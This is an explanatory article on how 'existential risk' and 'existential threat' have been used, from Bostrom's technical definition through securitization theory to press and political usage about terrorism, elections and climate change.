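# How "existential risk" lost its technical meaning in the press

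## What Bostrom meant by "existential risk"

An existential risk, as philosophers use the term, is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University, introduced the term in a 2002 paper, and many researchers who study threats such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI) still use it roughly as he did. In the news, the adjective has a much looser meaning. On 21 October 2026 Jim Lanzone, the chief executive of Yahoo, told a media conference in New York that AI search had become an "existential issue" for digital publishers, because it uses their articles to answer questions without sending readers to their sites. Katz (2026), in *Yahoo CEO Warns AI Poses 'Existential' Threat to Publishers*, reported the remark as a warning about the survival of those publishers, not of humanity.

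People who use "existential risk" in Bostrom's sense sometimes blame journalists for this gap. They say the press diluted the term until readers could no longer tell from it what was at stake. Whether that happened depends partly on history, since the phrase "existential threat" is decades older than Bostrom's paper. It also depends on exactly what he meant, which is stricter in some ways than a newspaper reader would guess and looser in others.

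### Scope and intensity

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that, if it came about, would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or else "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He arrived at this definition by sorting risks on a grid.

One side of the grid is scope, meaning the size of the group at risk. Bostrom used three sizes: personal, local and global, where global takes in the whole of humankind and its successors. The other side is intensity, meaning how badly each person in that group would fare. An endurable risk may do enormous damage, but the group can recover from it or find ways to live with it. A terminal risk either kills its targets or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their chance at the kind of life they want. Three sizes and two intensities make six boxes, which Bostrom filled with these examples:

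| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

"Existential risk" is Bostrom's name for a risk that is both global and terminal, which excludes many events that most people would call catastrophes. He classed moderate global warming, a major worldwide recession and a world war fought with conventional weapons as global endurable risks, because humanity could eventually recover from them, though he added that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable. Researchers now often use "global catastrophic risk" for a danger of very great worldwide harm from which humanity might still recover. Bostrom excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan for a different reason. He thought it might be terminal for the cities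 under attack, but it would not permanently destroy humankind's potential.

Bostrom treated probability as a third dimension, separate from the other two, so "existential" describes how much is at stake, not how likely the loss is. He counted the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because there was some concern at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but for him a risk exists wherever the best estimate at the time gives the bad outcome some chance. A reader who takes "existential" as a measure of how worried to be will misread him, because the term can include a very unlikely event and exclude a near-certain disaster.

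### Where the publishers fit

Bostrom's grid already classes a threat that would end one people as local and terminal. His examples are genocide and permanent enslavement.

A company fits Bostrom's categories less neatly because he measured intensity by what happens to individuals. For most of its staff, a bankruptcy is endurable, since they can look for other work. It is terminal only if the company itself counts as the victim, but people ordinarily talk about companies that way. On that reading, Lanzone's "existential issue" is also a local terminal risk, because the company would be destroyed and the harm would be confined to it.

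This is the *relative sense* of the word, a threat to the existence of some named thing, such as a state, a company or a profession. It keeps Bostrom's intensity but drops his scope. It is still a careful use of the word, because the thing really might stop existing, and naming it tells the reader what is at stake. In the looser *intensifier sense*, "existential" means "very serious", and nobody expects anything to cease to exist, so this sense drops both the scope and the intensity.

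At least some journalists know that they use "existential" in more than one sense. The Information's newsletter item *AI Executives Fret About Existential Threat AI Poses—to Publishers* covered a court filing by The New York Times Company and other news publishers in a copyright lawsuit. Its writer joked that people in AI worry about the technology wiping out publishers as well as humanity. The joke depends on readers expecting the headline to name the human race instead of publishers.

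### A catastrophe in which nobody dies

News readers are least likely to guess the second half of Bostrom's definition, which covers outcomes that permanently and drastically curtail potential. The personal row of his grid helps explain it. Besides death, Bostrom listed permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as terminal outcomes for one person. The prisoner may live to be ninety but has lost most of what that life could have held.

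Bostrom imagined a fundamentalist movement that comes to dominate the world and then acquires surveillance or mind-control technology good enough to make any revolt hopeless. This would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died and people went on working and raising children under that government for a million years, because humanity would never get to try anything else. In another version, a small group controls the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and uses it to impose the group's values on the world permanently.

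Bostrom classed a "Nazi-style Reich" that lasted a decade as an endurable risk, however horrible, though he noted that it could be terminal for the people and groups it persecuted. An equally cruel regime that covered the world and could never fall would belong in the last box of the grid, existential risk, because it would be permanent.

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts existential risks into four classes, with names that echo T. S. Eliot. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In "crunches", humanity survives but never reaches what Bostrom called posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and longer lives. In "shrieks", it reaches posthumanity, but only a narrow and undesirable version of what was possible. "Whimpers" are slow, irrevocable declines after posthumanity is reached. Bostrom thought crunches much less probable than bangs, but gave shrieks a substantial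 probability.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom restated the definition as a threat of premature extinction for Earth-originating intelligent life, or of permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. He also gave the four classes plainer names: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation (humanity reaches an advanced state that is bad beyond repair) and subsequent ruination (humanity reaches a good advanced state, then permanently loses it).

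In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) later defined existential risks more briefly as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He included unrecoverable collapse and inescapable dystopia along with extinction. His definition excludes new dark ages, just as Bostrom's excludes temporary ones. People who work on these risks also commonly use the term for both extinction and permanent catastrophes that humanity survives. A reference page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, gives "human extinction or permanent global totalitarianism" as its two examples.

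Bostrom's meaning, in any of these wordings, is the *technical sense*. Many people use "existential risk" to mean only human extinction, which is the *extinction-only sense*. The mistake is easy to make because extinction is the clearest case and can be understood without a theory about potential. The extinction-only sense keeps the scope of the technical sense but leaves out permanent tyranny and collapse without recovery.

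Under Bostrom's definition, the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* is neither necessary nor quite sufficient for an existential catastrophe, because the definition covers all intelligent life that began on Earth. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre he founded in 2005, explained this in an FAQ quoted on the Alignment Forum page. If humans evolved into another species, merged with intelligent machines or were replaced by them, that would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, though it might be if those successors had far worse lives. For most purposes, "human extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential" is close enough, and the difference matters in few news stories.

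### Three questions to ask of a sentence

Three questions are usually enough to tell the four senses apart. What is under threat? Would it cease to exist? Could it recover?

| Sense | What is under threat? | Would it cease to exist? | Could it recover? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | Humanity and its long-term potential | Perhaps; it might also survive with its potential gone | No |
| Extinction-only | Humanity | Yes | No |
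| Relative | A named thing, such as a state or a company | Yes | Usually not, though humanity carries on |
| Intensifier | Almost anything | No | Usually |

Take four invented sentences.

"A world dictatorship that could never fall would be an existential risk" uses the term in its technical sense, because the threat is to humanity and there would be no way back. Humanity would go on existing, so a reader who considered only survival would take "existential" as mere emphasis.

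In the sentence "No dictatorship is an existential risk, because people would live through it," the writer also has humanity in mind, but uses the extinction-only sense, in which nothing humanity survives counts as an existential risk. This sentence contradicts the first one, though neither writer is wrong about dictatorships.

The sentence "The new bridge is an existential threat to the ferry company" uses "existential" in the relative sense. The company might well close permanently, but everyone else would cross the river faster. Lanzone's remark about publishers is another example of this sense.

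In the sentence "Late buses have become an existential problem for commuters," the word "existential" only adds emphasis. The delays don't threaten the commuters' existence, and they probably don't threaten the existence of the buses either.

Real sentences are often harder to classify. "An asteroid is an existential risk because it could kill everyone" fits the technical and extinction-only senses equally well, and readers could tell which is meant only from what the writer says about tyranny or collapse. If a writer says only that "AI is an existential threat", readers have to guess who or what is threatened. The difference between the relative and intensifier senses can depend on what the speaker expects. An executive who calls a bad year "existential" may be forecasting bankruptcy or may just be worried.

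The third question is the hardest to answer from the evidence, because recovery is always a forecast. Bostrom was unsure about nuclear war. Survivors might rebuild, or they might find that their ancestors had used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals, and stay at a primitive level for good. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Kritika Maheshwari observed that a pandemic may not end humanity's future by itself, but may combine with a failure to deal with other dangers to cause a permanent collapse. So a global catastrophic risk can also be an existential one, if there is a real chance that the world never recovers. Scholars disagree about other boundaries of the definition too. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) examined a later form of the grid, from a 2008 book, in which an existential risk has "transgenerational"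 scope and so affects every generation that could come to exist.

### Why permanence matters

People who use the technical sense defend it mainly because of those future generations. They claim that existential risks deserve priority over other terrible things because the loss would be permanent.

Bostrom's argument is partly practical. Societies have mostly learned to handle danger by trial and error, limiting the damage when something goes wrong and doing better next time. He argued that this cannot work for a disaster that leaves no next time, so people would have to foresee existential risks and pay to prevent them without ever having seen one happen. Ord also argued that these risks allow no second chances.

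The other part is the size of the loss. Bostrom wrote that if the welfare of future people counts, it multiplies the harm of an existential catastrophe by a further factor that depends on how much one discounts future benefits. He put a number on this in another paper, *Astronomical Waste*, which the Alignment Forum page quotes at length. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay to human progress that people today could cause or prevent would last only years or decades. He concluded that for a utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest total of well-being, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the future could hold a billion good years, one per cent of it is 10 million years.

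The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If each year counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, an endless future is worth only about a hundred years like the present one, and cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about one year. People who think we owe nothing to those who may never be born will also reject the larger figure, though they can still want to prevent extinction for the sake of everyone now alive.

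But anyone who accepts Bostrom's premises has a strong reason to use a different name for recoverable disasters. By the same arithmetic, a catastrophe that set civilisation back by fifty years would take away about fifty of the billion years, as well as causing suffering and death.

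## "Existential threat" before it was said of AI, 1950s to 2013

Writers were using "existential threat" by the late 1950s, more than forty years before Bostrom's 2002 paper, so journalists probably did not get the term from him and then dilute it. When politicians and reporters began using the phrase regularly, they were mostly talking about the survival of countries. The adjective "existential" is centuries older than the phrase, and by the 1950s it already had two quite different meanings.

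### An old adjective and a newer philosophy

"Existential" originally just meant "relating to existence". Merriam-Webster's *Trending* (2020) quotes an example from 1656. The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example is from 1693, according to the Grammarphobia blog post *An existential question*. It comes from a translation of a Latin exercise that Thomas Barlow, a future Bishop of Lincoln, wrote as a student at Oxford. Barlow asked whether it is better not to exist than to be miserable, and reasoned that annihilation would deprive a person of an "existential good", meaning the good of existing. Bostrom uses the adjective in much the same way, but applies it to humanity rather than to one person.

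Existentialism gave "existential" another meaning. The philosophy began with Søren Kierkegaard in the 1840s and became famous through Jean-Paul Sartre. It is about how individuals who are free, and know they will die, can make something of their lives. The word "existentialism" entered English in 1941. *Existential threat* (2015), Dot Wordsworth's language column in The Spectator, gives the same date for "existential", but the adjective was nearly three centuries old by then.

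To an existentialist, an "existential crisis" is a crisis of meaning, which even a healthy person can have. The psychologist Viktor Frankl, a survivor of Auschwitz, wrote of an "existential vacuum" in modern life, according to the University of Richmond's *Word of the Week! Existential*. In *Dynamics of Faith* (1957), the Protestant theologian Paul Tillich called the certitude of faith "existential" because it involved a person's whole existence, in a chapter that Religion Online reproduces as *What Faith is Not*. Elsewhere in the book, he called the risk of faith existential too, since believers who devote themselves to the wrong thing have staked their whole being on it. Tillich therefore described a risk as existential 45 years before Bostrom did, but in a different sense.

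The general press also used this vocabulary. Time's profile of Tillich, *To Be or Not to Be*, described how victims of "existential anxiety" try to escape it through frenetic activity or the worship of success. Merrill Perlman, a former New York Times copy chief, later warned in Columbia Journalism Review's *Dissecting dystopia* (2016) that the philosophical word and the plain adjective are hard to separate, and advised writers to make clear which they mean.

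### Counting the phrase in books

The best-known evidence on "existential threat" comes from Google's Ngram tool, which charts how often a phrase appears in books from each year. The magazine Skeptic (2016) found that the phrase came into use in the late 1950s and stayed rare until the early 1980s. Its use then rose steadily from about 1983 to 2001, and steeply after that. Damon Linker described the same pattern in The Week's *Our dangerous addiction to political hyperbole*, using data that ended in 2008. Both relied on Google's chart, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Merriam-Webster dates the phrase to the 1960s. Dictionary.com says it spread between the 1960s and the 1980s and became much more common in the 1990s and early 2000s.

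These dates differ in detail, but all of them put the phrase well before Bostrom's paper, with nearly two decades of steady growth before it appeared. The steepest rise overlaps with his early work, but Skeptic and Linker both connected that rise with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also looked up "existential threat", whereas Bostrom's term was "existential risk".

The earliest writers' meaning is much less certain. Skeptic thought they were most likely describing thermonuclear war, and Dictionary.com also suggests that the phrase "perhaps" spread because of nuclear weapons. If so, some of the first uses may have been close to the extinction-only sense, because many people during the Cold War feared that a nuclear exchange would end civilisation or kill everyone. This is a reasonable guess, but neither source gives an example from the period.

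Merriam-Webster gives an early example from the Orlando Sentinel of 15 March 1967, which quoted the Reverend Thaxton Springfield on "the basic existential threat of existence and its meaning". He considered this the greatest threat of the century to women entering their thirties. He was worried that their lives would feel empty, not that they would die. One quotation can't settle where the phrase came from, but existentialism was fashionable in the late 1950s and is at least as plausible a source as nuclear strategy.

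Google's chart can't be used to decide between them, because it counts words without sorting their meanings. A sermon on the purpose of life and a book about Soviet missiles would both raise the total. So would a book arguing that terrorism is *not* an existential threat, as several writers did after 2001. The chart is also only indirect evidence about journalism, since it covers books, and counts of television news begin only in 2009.

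### Threats to the survival of a state

Four years before Bostrom's paper, scholars of international relations had already made "existential threat" a technical term of their own. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde accepted the traditional view that security is about survival, but asked how people come to see an issue as a matter of survival. Their answer was "securitization", which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes as a speech act in which talking about an issue as urgent and a matter of life and death helps to make it a security issue. A government that persuades people of such a threat can justify measures they would not accept in ordinary politics.

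The three scholars applied this to economic, environmental, societal and political matters as well as military ones. Diskaya's *Towards a Critical Securitization Theory* describes the threat in their theory as one to "some object". This is the relative sense, with the thing in danger left unspecified. Naming a country or an economy as the object does not loosen the term, because the theory was built for that.

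English grammar makes it easy to write "existential threat" without specifying whose existence is threatened. Wordsworth pointed out in The Spectator that an existential threat is a threat to existence, whereas an Islamist threat is not a threat to Islamists. When one journalist wrote of "the existential threat of global warming", Wordsworth could not tell whose existence he meant, and concluded that the phrase had come to mean "deadly threat".

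Israel is the country most closely associated with the phrase. Abulof (2014) writes in *Deep Securitization and Israel's "Demographic Demon"* that Israeli public discourse "abounds with 'existential threats'" to the Jewish people and their state. Haim Ramon, a former justice minister, told the official inquiry into Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon that anyone who attacked the country within its 1967 borders wanted to destroy it, and that such attacks would eventually amount to an existential threat.

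Israeli researchers have also tried to define the phrase strictly. In *Existential Threat Scenarios to the State of Israel*, Winter, Michael and Shiloah (2020) wrote that the critical question is whether the state could recover within a reasonable time. If it could, the threat is severe but not existential. Their definition covers threats to the state's identity as well as its physical survival, so it would count as a loss if Israel survived but ceased to be Jewish and democratic. Both features have close parallels in Bostrom's definition, but Winter and colleagues were concerned with a single state and treated research on the annihilation of humanity as a separate field.

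They also noted that Israelis use the phrase for much smaller matters, including falling standards in schools. Even for grave threats, its meaning varies. In *How Is Existential Threat Related to Intergroup Conflict?* (2016), Hirschberger, Ein-Dor and colleagues found no agreed definition among psychologists, so they built a questionnaire that separated four concerns: one's own death, the physical destruction of one's people, the loss of their identity, and their past victimisation. Fear of Iran's nuclear programme is about physical destruction, while the fear that Israel might become a binational state is about identity.

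The distinction mattered politically, because two Israelis can agree that their country faces an existential threat and still want opposite policies. In a study of 170 people, a preoccupation with past victimisation statistically helped explain why hawks supported hardline policies, while concern about losing the group's identity helped explain why doves supported conciliatory ones. A further study of 503 people found a similar pattern, though during open conflict fear of physical destruction also played a part among hawks.

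In 2010 a HuffPost columnist complained that the phrase had "recently entered the political lexicon, courtesy of Israeli paranoia". The column was a polemic against Israeli policy, and it was wrong about the phrase's history. The phrase had been in books for about fifty years, and American officials had spent much of the previous decade applying it to al-Qaeda. But the columnist also asked whether Iran endangered the lives of Israel's inhabitants or the country's character as a state for the Jewish people, and argued that the ambiguity helped those who wanted a war. The phrase was indeed ambiguous, and Winter and colleagues later dealt with this by counting both kinds of threat.

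### Al-Qaeda

After September 2001, the phrase became common in discussion of the war on terror. The Australian news site Crikey recalled that Dick Cheney, Condoleezza Rice and Tony Blair had all applied the word "existential" to terrorism, and that it became so common that the New York Times columnist William Safire wrote about its overuse. Safire died in 2009, so people were complaining about the word's overuse before newspapers wrote much about extinction from AI.

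Others denied that terrorism was an existential threat to the United States. In September 2006, the Cato Unbound essay *Terror Theology* mocked the "believers" who held this view and called their position more theological than analytical. *Hardly Existential* (Mueller and Stewart, 2010) cited an estimate by Marc Sageman, a former intelligence officer, that al-Qaeda's core had fewer than 150 members, though other estimates ran to more than 500. It compared terrorism with other dangers to life in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and concluded that the risk from terrorism was low enough to be acceptable by the standards regulators commonly use.

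Mueller and Stewart also criticized Bruce Riedel, who had advised President Obama on terrorism. Riedel called al-Qaeda's threat to the United States "existential" after the 2009 arrest of Najibullah Zazi, who the government said had trained with the group in Pakistan. Mueller and Stewart replied that Zazi had apparently spent most of a year failing to work out how to make his bomb, and that the country's existence was "unlikely to be expunged anytime soon".

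This is a good rebuttal, but it doesn't show that Riedel had changed the word's meaning. Someone who calls terrorism "existential" because they wrongly believe terrorists could destroy the United States is using the word in the relative sense and is mistaken about terrorists. Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, is more likely to have used it as an intensifier. He called the threat "a significant existential" one in an interview that *Terrorism and Counterterrorism Since 9/11* dates to March 2008. Mueller and Stewart wondered what an insignificant one would be like. If "existential" had still meant that the country might cease to exist, "significant" would have added nothing.

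### Two lines of usage

Bostrom's "existential risk" developed alongside these uses of "existential threat", but among a much smaller group of people. Word Spy, a dictionary of new words, traces the abbreviation *x-risk* to the title of a 2007 post about a talk by Bostrom. Its next example is from November 2012, on LessWrong, a forum where people already discussed the subject. Its first example from a general publication is from 2014, when the Chronicle of Higher Education quoted Jaan Tallinn, a donor to research on these risks. The abbreviation is an imperfect guide to how many people used the full term, and a proper comparison would need counts of both phrases sorted by meaning. Even so, a term with so small a following is unlikely to have supplied the vocabulary of Cheney and Blair, who already had a long-established phrase to use.

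Bostrom's own usage has drawn a complaint similar to the one his readers make about the press. *Calamity Theory*, a critical book on the study of existential risk, objects that researchers in the field never discuss what "existential" means and ignore its history in existentialism. That history matters to anyone who associates the word with Sartre, but it gives existentialists no special claim to it, since Barlow was using the plain adjective two centuries before Kierkegaard wrote. A contributor to the Oxford University Press blog (2024) also considered whether the word's older meaning, an anxious search for purpose and identity, was being corrupted. The contributor thought "existential" had become a bit of a buzzword but was not worried.

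In January 2013, James Landau asked the American Dialect Society's mailing list whether news reports had reduced "existential" to "a meaningless intensifier". He cited four headlines: one on mass unemployment as a threat to the euro, one in which the congressman Barney Frank denied that terrorism was an existential threat to America, one on the "existential value" of Twitter, and Businessweek's "Facebook Profit Shows Existential Risk for Social Network".

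John Baker replied that these all seemed to use "existential" as the adjective from "existence", so an existential threat is a threat to something's existence. He was right about most of them. The euro might have collapsed, Facebook might have failed, and Frank was denying that America would fail. Only "existential value" is hard to explain that way. Laurence Horn of Yale asked in his reply, *existential* (2013), whether the usage had become popular through discussions of the possible destruction of Israel by missiles from Iran, or perhaps from Saddam Hussein's Iraq. All three men had seen "existential risk" in a headline about Facebook, but none of them mentioned Bostrom or human extinction.

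## How the phrase spread through politics and the news, 2014 to early 2023

American cable news channels began to use "existential threat" more often in 2014, the year the jihadist group Islamic State captured large parts of Iraq and Syria. Over the next nine years, politicians and reporters called many other things existential, including presidential elections, climate change, Bitcoin's troubles and a change in the rules for salad dressing. Columnists complained about this use of the word, and a linguist eventually defended it. Bostrom rarely came up in the news coverage, the political speech or the debate about the word.

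### Cable news and Islamic State

The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, measured the monthly airtime on CNN, MSNBC and Fox News that mentioned "existential threat" or "existential threats", starting in July 2009. According to its report *We're Talking More And More About 'Existential Threats' Since 2014*, the total rose steadily on all three channels after 2014, and much of the discussion in late 2014 and early 2015 was about Islamic State.

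Islamic State may have started the phrase's rise, but it can't account for all of it. The GDELT Project's *ISIS Is Getting Less And Less Media Coverage* found that the group had largely faded from television news since the end of 2017, apart from one brief burst of coverage. Cable news kept using the phrase about other things.

Like the book data, this count doesn't sort mentions by meaning, and it includes denials. President Obama made one in CNN's *Interview with President Barack Obama* (1 February 2015), after Fareed Zakaria told him that some people thought he played down terrorism. Obama answered that Americans should not give terrorists a victory by suggesting that they were "an existential threat to the United States or the world order". He accepted that they could do harm, but argued that the country could control its own response. He warned against torture, which would undermine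 the country's values, and against deploying occupying armies, which would drain its economy.

Obama used the relative sense carefully here. He named two things that might cease to exist, so anyone who disagreed knew what they had to show.

Even so, some people lost track of what he meant within days. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2015), in *Obama Says Terrorism Is Not an Existential Threat*, agreed with the president, then listed dangers he did consider existential: climate change, a comet, intelligent robots and genetically engineered viruses. He called these threats "to humanity", shifting from the survival of a country to the survival of a species without saying so. He also linked to a paper that was probably Bostrom's, since his readers used its terms "shrieks" and global terminal risks. One reader asked whether Obama had meant a terminal risk to everyone, to the United States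 or to the world order, and concluded, "I'm not sure even now", although the quotation at the top of the page contained Obama's answer.

### From the 2016 election to the word of the year

Merrill Perlman collected examples from the 2016 presidential campaign in her Columbia Journalism Review column. A Boston Globe columnist thought Donald Trump's claim that Hillary Clinton would destroy the country "from within" implied that her victory would be an existential threat to the United States. A Vox writer reported that several commentators saw Trump as an existential threat to some Americans. Another columnist said Tea Party supporters saw an existential threat "to our lives" in a socialist agenda. The chief executive of The New York Times called it "an existential question" whether Trump would change his style.

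The first three examples all say what was threatened, but it is hard to tell what would have happened to it. The United States would presumably have continued to exist under President Clinton, and a threat "to our lives" might mean that people would die or have to live differently. Perlman doubted that the context made any of the examples clear.

In June 2019, Joe Biden told a rally in Iowa that President Trump was "literally an existential threat to America". Searches for "existential" on Dictionary.com rose by more than 1,000 per cent. The site's editors explained that Biden thought Trump was undermining the core values that make the country what it is. On that reading, he was talking about the loss of national identity, which Israeli researchers also count as an existential threat, and "literally" did not mean that America would disappear.

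Dictionary.com chose "existential" as its word of the year for 2019. Its editors said the word captured a sense of grappling with survival, "literally and figuratively", and connected it with news about climate change, gun violence and democratic institutions. The evidence was strongest for climate change and democracy. Searches for "existential" had jumped by 179 per cent in February, after Senator Bernie Sanders called climate change "an existential crisis". For gun violence, the editors mostly cited searches for other words, such as "manifesto" and "white supremacy". A lighter reason for the choice was Forky, a plastic spork in *Toy Story 4* who thinks he is rubbish and has to accept that he is a toy. The choice therefore reflected both the fear of ceasing to exist and the older, existentialist crisis of meaning.

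By 2019 "existential" had become a favourite word of Democratic politicians, and in 2025 the think tank Third Way advised them to stop using "existential threat". In a fact check of the party's October 2019 debate, AP wrote that the word had "perhaps lost its literal meaning", because politicians used it when nobody's existence was at stake. Its example was Senator Cory Booker, who had said that abortion rights faced an existential threat because two Planned Parenthood clinics in Ohio were closing. The example was a poor one, because a right can cease to exist, and in June 2022 the Supreme Court ended the federal constitutional right to abortion. Booker may have exaggerated the importance of two clinics, but he could well have been using the word in the relative sense.

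### Is climate change existential?

The longest argument about the word was over climate change. At a Democratic debate in July 2019, Booker called it "the crisis that is existential", and Governor Jay Inslee of Washington said that "literally the survival of humanity on this planet" was in the hands of the next president. FactCheck.org objected in *FactChecking July's Round Two Debate* (2019) that this language could mislead, because climate scientists don't expect warming to eliminate the human race. Booker had not said whose existence he meant, but Inslee had made a claim about extinction, though he also mentioned "civilization as we know it".

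Sanders didn't say what was threatened either. "We're forgetting about the existential threat of climate change," he said at the October debate. In *FactChecking the October Democratic Debate*, FactCheck.org admitted that it was not entirely clear what politicians meant by the word, but ruled that it was incorrect "if taken literally to mean the end of humanity". AP checked the same remark and took Sanders to mean that the Earth and life on it would end. It had some reason to read him that way, because he had also accused fossil fuel executives of knowingly "destroying this world". The two organisations interpreted his remark differently, and each corrected its own interpretation.

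The progressive news site Common Dreams (2019) reported that people were ridiculing FactCheck.org for this. One Twitter user joked that climate change would "only MOSTLY eliminate human life". The people laughing saw the difference between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone as a quibble, but it may be the most important difference there is for people who use Bostrom's term.

Four months earlier, Kelsey Piper (2019) had explained this gap to Vox readers in *Will climate change kill everyone — or just lots and lots of people?* Researchers on existential risk care enormously whether a disaster leaves survivors, she wrote, but to everyone else the two outcomes "seem pretty similar". She thought the distinction mattered for decisions such as whether to spray aerosols into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, which might cool the planet but might also have disastrous side effects.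 That risk could be worth taking if the alternative were extinction, whereas devastating but survivable warming is a reason to hold spraying in reserve.

Piper was responding to a Vice story about a report from an Australian think tank, the Breakthrough National Centre for Climate Restoration. Vice's headline said there was a "high likelihood" that human civilisation would end within 30 years, and people shared the story more than 70,000 times on Facebook. The report itself had suggested that the world might reach a tipping point by then. Vice later changed the headline to say that civilisation would only start to end within 30 years, and published a rebuttal. Daniel Swain of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of six climate scientists who reviewed the report and the story, accepted that warming would pose "increasingly existential threats" to the most vulnerable people and to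 important ecosystems, but said this was not the "annihilation of intelligent life" that the report had claimed. That last phrase is very close to the first half of Bostrom's definition, so his technical sense probably played some part in this episode.

For *Climate change is a catastrophe. But is it an 'existential threat'?*, published in the environmental magazine Grist in March 2020, Osaka and Yoder (2020) interviewed researchers and asked Grist's Twitter followers what they understood by the phrase. About half of some 240 respondents thought it meant that climate change could wipe humans out completely. A quarter thought it meant a change in how people live, and a smaller group took it as a buzzword for showing that the speaker was serious. Grist called the poll "wildly unscientific", and it can't show how common each reading is among the general public, but it does show that the magazine's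 followers understood the phrase in at least three ways.

Experts were no more consistent. The table includes some who spoke to Grist, Piper and the fact-checkers, and three from a new group that Gizmodo questioned some years later for *Is Climate Change an Existential Threat?*

| Expert | Is climate change existential? | Sense | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benjamin Cook, NASA | Not for humanity, but it could be in a place where the current way of life becomes impossible | Relative | *FactChecking July’s Round Two Debate* |
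| Michael Oppenheimer, Princeton | For many species and ecosystems, but not for humanity | Relative | AP |
| Daniel Swain, UCLA | For particular groups of people, species and ecosystems, but not for humanity | Relative | Grist |
| John Halstead, Founders Pledge | Apparently not; even 10 degrees of warming would not bring down industrial civilisation | Technical | Piper |
| Seth Baum, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | It depends on the definition, but the words mean a risk to existence itself | Extinction-only | Gizmodo |
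| Michael Mann, University of Pennsylvania | Yes, for human civilisation | Relative | Gizmodo |
| Renée Lertzman, psychologist | Yes, because it makes people ask what it means to be human | Existentialist | Gizmodo |

Cook, Oppenheimer and Swain gave almost the same answer, which a headline could fairly have summarised as either yes or no. In 2019 FactCheck.org quoted Mann against Booker and Inslee, and later against Sanders, because he had said that talk of human extinction "simply cannot be defended scientifically". Yet when Gizmodo asked him whether climate change was an existential threat, he replied, "I don't think there is any question." This time he was talking about civilisation rather than the species. He still thought extinction very unlikely in all but the most severe scenarios, and he had already called climate change a threat to civilisation in 2019.

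The experts did disagree about whether warming could cause civilisation to collapse, which matters more than the choice of word. Mann found a collapse "easy to envision", and Baum worried about one too, while Halstead thought that even extreme warming would not cause it. Whether a collapse would count as existential under Bostrom's definition depends on whether the survivors could ever rebuild, which neither fact check considered. FactCheck.org established that scientists don't expect extinction, which is enough to reject "existential" if it means only extinction but leaves the technical sense open.

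Grist made a similar mistake. It concluded that climate change was probably not an existential threat "according to the scientific definition", which it took to mean the end of human life. Its source for the definition was Simon Beard of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but Beard had called extinction the "archetype" of an existential risk, which leaves room for other kinds. His centre also studies the collapse of civilisation, and he and his colleague Haydn Belfield urged researchers on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *The Climate Crisis as an Existential Threat*, to reconsider whether climate change belongs in their field. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people use the technical sense, made the same criticism of Piper's article. In a post titled *Quick thoughts on Kelsey Piper's article*, the member praised her for doing far better than most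 reporters but complained that she had conflated existential risk with extinction risk.

Some scholars blamed the concept itself. The book chapter *Existential Change* argues that "existential risk" is too vague and arbitrary for anyone ever to settle whether climate change is one, because the best-known definitions depend on a contestable idea of humanity's potential. Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022), in *The existential risk space of climate change*, thought better definitions could help. They observed that the public used "existential" for risks that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, would rate as high or very high. The IPCC had only recently begun to use the word much. Its 2022 report on climate impacts used it in the relative sense, for the danger that rising seas pose to small island states.

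Huggel and colleagues proposed that anyone who calls a climate risk existential should say whether it endangers the existence of a person, a community, a country or humanity. The danger would have to affect survival or basic needs, and a loss of well-being would not normally count. Under this rule, FactCheck.org would have had to ask Sanders whose existence he meant before deciding whether his sentence was true.

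### The columnists' complaints

In 2015, Dot Wordsworth asked in The Spectator whose existence global warming was supposed to threaten. She objected to sentences that didn't say who or what was threatened, but found nothing unclear about two other examples from the weeks around that January's attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. Max Hastings had written in the Daily Mail that Islamic fanatics "pose no existential threat as did Hitler's Germany", and a letter to The Times had called the attackers' ideology an existential threat to Islam itself.

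Later critics mostly objected to how often the word was used. An October 2017 essay, which the conservative site Hot Air excerpted, listed examples including Uber's threat to taxis, brain injuries in American football and bad press for Facebook. Artificial intelligence appeared twice, as a possible threat to humanity in Elon Musk's view and as a threat to radiologists who feared that software would replace them. Nearly all of these use the relative sense properly, as the essay half conceded when it noted that anything that can end can be paired with something that might hasten its end. The essay was mainly about a change of mood. It argued that everybody now predicted annihilation, when less than twenty years earlier such predictions had been for "cranks, alarmists, extremists and speculating academics".

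Others thought the word did political harm. Gregory Foster (2019), a professor at the National Defense University in Washington, called people who talk about existential threats sophists who "bamboozle us with alarmist hyperbole". Damon Linker, writing in The Week that February, blamed such exaggeration on competition for attention, especially on Twitter, where the most extreme statement tends to win. He cited a column in which David Brooks of The New York Times had called China an existential threat, as if it were about to launch a nuclear attack on the United States.

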